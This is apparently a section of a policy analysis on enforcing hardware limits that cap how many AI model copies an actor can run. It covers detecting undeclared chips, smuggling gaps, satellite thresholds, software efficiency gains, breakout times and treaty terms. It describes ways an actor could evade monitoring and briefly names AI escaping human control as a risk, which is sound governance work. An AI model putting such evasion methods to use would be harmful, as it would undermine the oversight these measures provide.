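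| Production limit | 5 weeks at first, longer only if old chips go unreplaced | Fewer chips for everyone | It leaves the existing stock in place |
| Restricted access to weights | 5 weeks | Tighter security | The actor already has the weights |

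## Keeping a hardware limit effective against hidden chips and better software

A limit of 120 servers holds the actor in the example to 12,000 copies only if the actor has no other chips and each server keeps running about 100 copies. Inspectors will find it hard to rule out other chips. The number of copies per server will almost certainly rise, because developers keep finding ways to run more of them on the same hardware.

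### Where enforcement fails first

In their survey of eight proposed agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks:

- stopping chips at monitored sites from breaking the rules
- making sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared

As dangerous work comes to need less hardware, they say, monitoring declared chips becomes more expensive but stays possible, because inspectors can check each chip separately. Tracking new chips also stays possible, because so few companies make them. For example, only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

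Enforcement fails at finding undeclared chips. Small sites are harder to find than large ones because they employ fewer people, leave fewer records, and resemble many more ordinary buildings. Yet the eight proposals include more measures for monitoring declared sites than for finding undeclared ones.

The tasks also depend on each other. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory onwards, a hidden stock can't grow, so inspectors need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement begins.

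### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and almost 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is 125 times as many as the actor in the example owns.

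An inspector may know who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the chips. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same share for 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

Both the total and the located share have since grown. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 sites with the power of about 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power. This implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents (12 million ÷ 0.27). The true figure for July may have been lower, because some of the sites were still under construction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the located share at 46 per cent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence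 interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

So public sources still don't show where about half of the world's AI computing power is. Most of it isn't really hidden, because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and would have to declare their sites under an agreement. The database also concentrates on large, recent data centres, mostly in the United States. Epoch AI warns that the database may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, and the actor's 1,000 servers would need only about 10 megawatts.

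Smuggled chips are a bigger worry, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of its estimates for China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $3 billion would buy 96,000 H100s, twelve times the actor's stock. Analysts could spot the gap because it was so large. A gap of about $30 million, the price of 120 servers, could easily pass for an accounting error.

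### What satellites and power records can find

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, so Koopmanschap and Barten trust satellite detection only for sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 960 chips in 120 servers are far below that. The threshold comes from one public test, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors can't be fully confident of finding even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner tries to hide it.

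Since a site's cooling needs depend on heat and not on computing power, more efficient chips let a site below the 10-megawatt threshold do more computing. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of 1,019,000 H100s and draws 824 megawatts. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site could have the computing power of about 12,400 H100s.

Electricity records aren't enough to find hidden chips. A power company would notice a customer that drew 10 megawatts day and night, but factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines do that too. There are also many more sites to check if the chips are kept in smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

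### What hidden chips do to the breakout time

Suppose the actor declares 120 servers and has others that inspectors don't know about. If the chips are H100s, the project of 10,000 copy-years would take:

| Undeclared servers | Undeclared chips | Total copies | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 43 weeks |
| 125 | 1,000 | 24,500 | 21 weeks |
| 880 | 7,040 | 100,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 137,000 | Under 4 weeks |

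A regulator can allow for this by subtracting the servers that inspectors might have missed:

Declared servers allowed = servers that give the desired breakout time − servers that inspectors can't rule out

For a breakout time of six months, the actor can have at most 200 servers in total, including hidden ones. If inspectors can rule out any hidden stock larger than 125 servers, the actor may declare 75. If they can only rule out stocks larger than 1,250 servers, no declared limit is low enough, because the hidden servers could finish the project in about four weeks on their own. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a cap of 10,000 copies. The regulator would also need sales records, factory records and informants.

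*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how often nuclear verification failed. The IAEA's early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections. Governments then agreed to rules that made it much easier to inspect a suspicious site, and Baker found no known major failure under them. An AI agreement could adopt such rules from the start, although finding a suspicious building would still be harder than investigating it.

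### Why the same chips run more copies each year

One reason is that smaller models catch up with larger ones. According to Epoch AI, by May 2026 Kimi K2.6, a model anyone could download, scored close to what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored in August 2025 on an index that combines many tests. A smaller model needs less memory and less arithmetic per token, so a server can run more copies of it.

Lower-precision arithmetic also saves memory, because developers can store each of a model's parameters in fewer bits, usually with a small loss of accuracy. At eight bits each, Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters would fill 1,000 GB, too much for a server with eight H100s and 640 GB of memory. At four bits they take up 500 GB, which leaves 140 GB for the copies.

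Serving software improves too. Reading a user's input keeps a chip's processors busy, while writing the reply mostly keeps its memory busy. Older software did these in turn, but newer software reads the next batch of inputs while it writes the current replies. In Epoch AI's theoretical model of a 72-chip rack serving 870 users, this overlap cuts the time for each batch of 1,000-token replies from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3 seconds, so the same rack produces about two-thirds more.

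Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next few tokens and the main model to check them all at once. It raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI thinks most large providers already use it, and an actor that already uses it has this gain already.

Newer chips also raise the number of copies that can run under a hardware limit. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives almost 1.8, so each H100-equivalent could run nearly 80 per cent more agents than a year before. H100-equivalents miss this gain because they don't count better memory or links. If a limit of 960 H100-equivalents had let the actor replace old chips with new ones, the actor could have gone from 12,000 copies to about 21,000 in that year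 without breaching it.

Gains appear much faster when measured by price. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Competition and cheaper hardware also lower prices, so the number of copies each server can run has probably risen more slowly.

World totals of AI computing capacity are a poor guide to copies per server because they mostly reflect new purchases. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The totals still matter because the more chips the world has, the easier it is for an actor to buy or rent some that nobody is tracking.

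### How fast the limit has to fall

Suppose the number of copies each server can run doubles every year, which is modest compared with the fall in prices. The 120 servers that could run 12,000 copies can run 24,000 after one year and 96,000 after three, almost as many as all 1,000 servers could run at the start. By then, the breakout time for the test project has fallen from 43 weeks to a little over five.

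To hold the number of copies steady, the permitted stock has to shrink as fast as the copies per server grow. If copies per server are multiplied by *g* each year, then after *t* years:

Copies = servers × 100 × *g*ᵗ

Setting this equal to the original 12,000 copies gives:

Servers allowed = 120 ÷ *g*ᵗ

Cut needed each year = 1 − 1/*g*

| Yearly growth in copies per server | Cut needed each year | Servers allowed after one year | After three years |
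|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 80 | 36 |
| 2 times | 50% | 60 | 15 |
| 4 times | 75% | 30 | 2 |
| 9 times | 89% | 13 | None |

The actor wouldn't lose any permitted copies, since 60 servers would run 12,000 of them after a year. But it would have to give up half its hardware, including chips it may have bought only months earlier.

Inspectors also have to find smaller and smaller hidden stocks, because undeclared servers benefit from the same software. If the number of copies each server can run doubles every year, 125 hidden servers go from 12,500 copies to 100,000 in three years. Cutting the declared stock to 15 servers would not reduce that number. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors who can find a site with 10,000 chips today need to be able to find one with 5,000 next year and 1,250 in three years.

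The enforcement breaking point is Koopmanschap and Barten's term for the amount of hardware below which a measure stops working. As software improves, the hardware needed for a fixed amount of AI work eventually falls below that point, so nobody can police that work indefinitely by counting chips. The six ways of checking compliance that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and 120 servers hold only 960 chips.

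Some harmful work already needs much less than that. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, another model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. One H100 cost about 30 times as much as one of these attacks in 2025. A stock limit can still slow large projects, but it can't stop attacks this cheap.

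### Consumer graphics cards

Most proposals for hardware limits cover only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis and leave to later research whether such cards could be used for a breach.

Gaming cards are a poor substitute for AI servers when running a model as large as the actor's best, mostly because they have too little memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card launched in 2025, has 32 GB. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the stand-in for the actor's best model, takes up 805 GB, so its weights alone would require 26 of these cards. The cards would also have to exchange data over much slower links than those inside an AI server.

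A smaller model would fit on one card. With 30 billion parameters at four bits each, it would take up 15 GB and leave 17 GB for the working memory of its copies. If each copy needed 1.9 GB, the amount DeepSeek-V3 uses for a context of 27,000 tokens, one card could run eight copies. About 1,250 cards could then run 10,000 copies, although these would be much less able than copies of the actor's best model.

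Gaming cards therefore don't matter much yet for a cap on copies of the most capable models. They would matter if a model of about 30 billion parameters could do the dangerous work, and small models keep improving. A regulator could check every few months by giving a safe version of the task to the best model that fits on one card. If the model succeeded, adding gaming cards to the limit would hardly help, because millions of people own them and no register could track them all.

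### Ways to keep the limit up to date

The simplest remedy is to revise the limit on a schedule. Baker suggests that a threshold for computing power should ideally change over time, so that it still covers high-risk AI development as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. How often to revise it depends on how fast copies per server grow. If they double every year and the regulator resets the limit to 12,000 copies at each review, the actor's capacity just before the next review will be:

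| Time between reviews | Copies just before the next review |
|---|---|
| One year | 24,000 |
| Six months | 17,000 |
| Three months | 14,300 |

Frequent reviews keep the limit tighter, but each one gives owners a chance to lobby against the next cut. A formula agreed in advance would avoid some of this lobbying. The regulator would test how many copies a declared server can run, and the permitted stock of hardware would fall automatically as that number rises. The weakness is that the test could undercount, because an actor with better software than the regulator's has a strong reason to keep it secret.

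The unit of the limit matters as well. Like a limit on the number of centrifuges, a limit that simply counts chips ignores how much more the newer ones can do:

| Unit of the limit | What can still increase the number of copies |
|---|---|
| Chips or servers | Newer chips, better software and smaller models |
| H100-equivalents | Better memory and links, better software and smaller models |
| Measured inference performance | Better software and smaller models |
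| Copies of a stated ability, running all day | Only gains that the regulator's tests miss |

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which would suit a limit on inference performance. A limit of 12,000 copies running all day goes further by capping the work itself, at about 33 copy-years a day. This limit also depends most on testing, and test results depend partly on how well engineers have tuned the software. A regulator would have to specify the model, context length and speed, then repeat the test whenever any of them changed.

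Limits on chip production stop hidden stocks from growing and keep newer chips from raising the number of copies per server. They don't stop software from improving on the chips that already exist. They could also weaken over time. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, but if simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work, more factories could make them.

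Restricting efficiency research would directly slow software improvements. MIRI's draft treaty bans such research for training, and a copy cap would need a similar ban for inference. If copies per server grew 1.5 times a year instead of doubling, the actor could keep 36 servers after three years instead of 15. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban could slow progress. Such a ban would be very hard to enforce, because the research needs few people and little equipment, and the actor's 10,000 permitted copies could do much of it. It would also forbid work that saves every other user money and electricity.

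A formula with reviews every three months looks like the most practical of these remedies for declared chips. The best protection against hidden chips is to track new chips from the factory before the agreement begins, because every month of delay adds chips that inspectors may later have to find.

### When to relax a limit

A limit that has to shrink every year will eventually become unworkable, so the countries setting it need to decide in advance what should happen then. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the researcher Lennart Finke asks what conditions should let countries relax a cap on the computing power used to train AI. He reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly say how a country can leave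 early.

Finke wants any condition for lifting the limit to show accurately whether the danger has passed, and he ranks this above respect for national sovereignty, ease of checking and precedent. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to check, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers could spend the final months preparing to expand. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence, because AI that is safe under the limit may be dangerous without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident deliberately. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, but experts don't agree on how much is enough.

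He therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

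A four-month notice period would be short for the actor in the example. It could use that time to prepare a site for servers in storage, and perhaps have them running soon after it left. MIRI's draft treaty has a 12-month notice period, which gives others more time to respond but may make governments less willing to join.

Finke acknowledges that a cap on computing power doesn't stop progress, because better data and algorithms continue to improve AI. He imagines countries raising the cap in steps as AI becomes safer. But a fixed stock limit already becomes looser every year. If copies per server doubled each year, 120 servers could run 384,000 copies after five years, and the breakout time for the test project would fall from 43 weeks to less than ten days. To keep the limit at 12,000 copies, the countries would have to cut the stock to fewer than four servers by then, and to less than one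 by the end of the two-year extension if they took it. A five-year agreement would therefore need a schedule for lowering the number of servers from its first day, whatever conditions the new organisation later proposed for allowing more copies.
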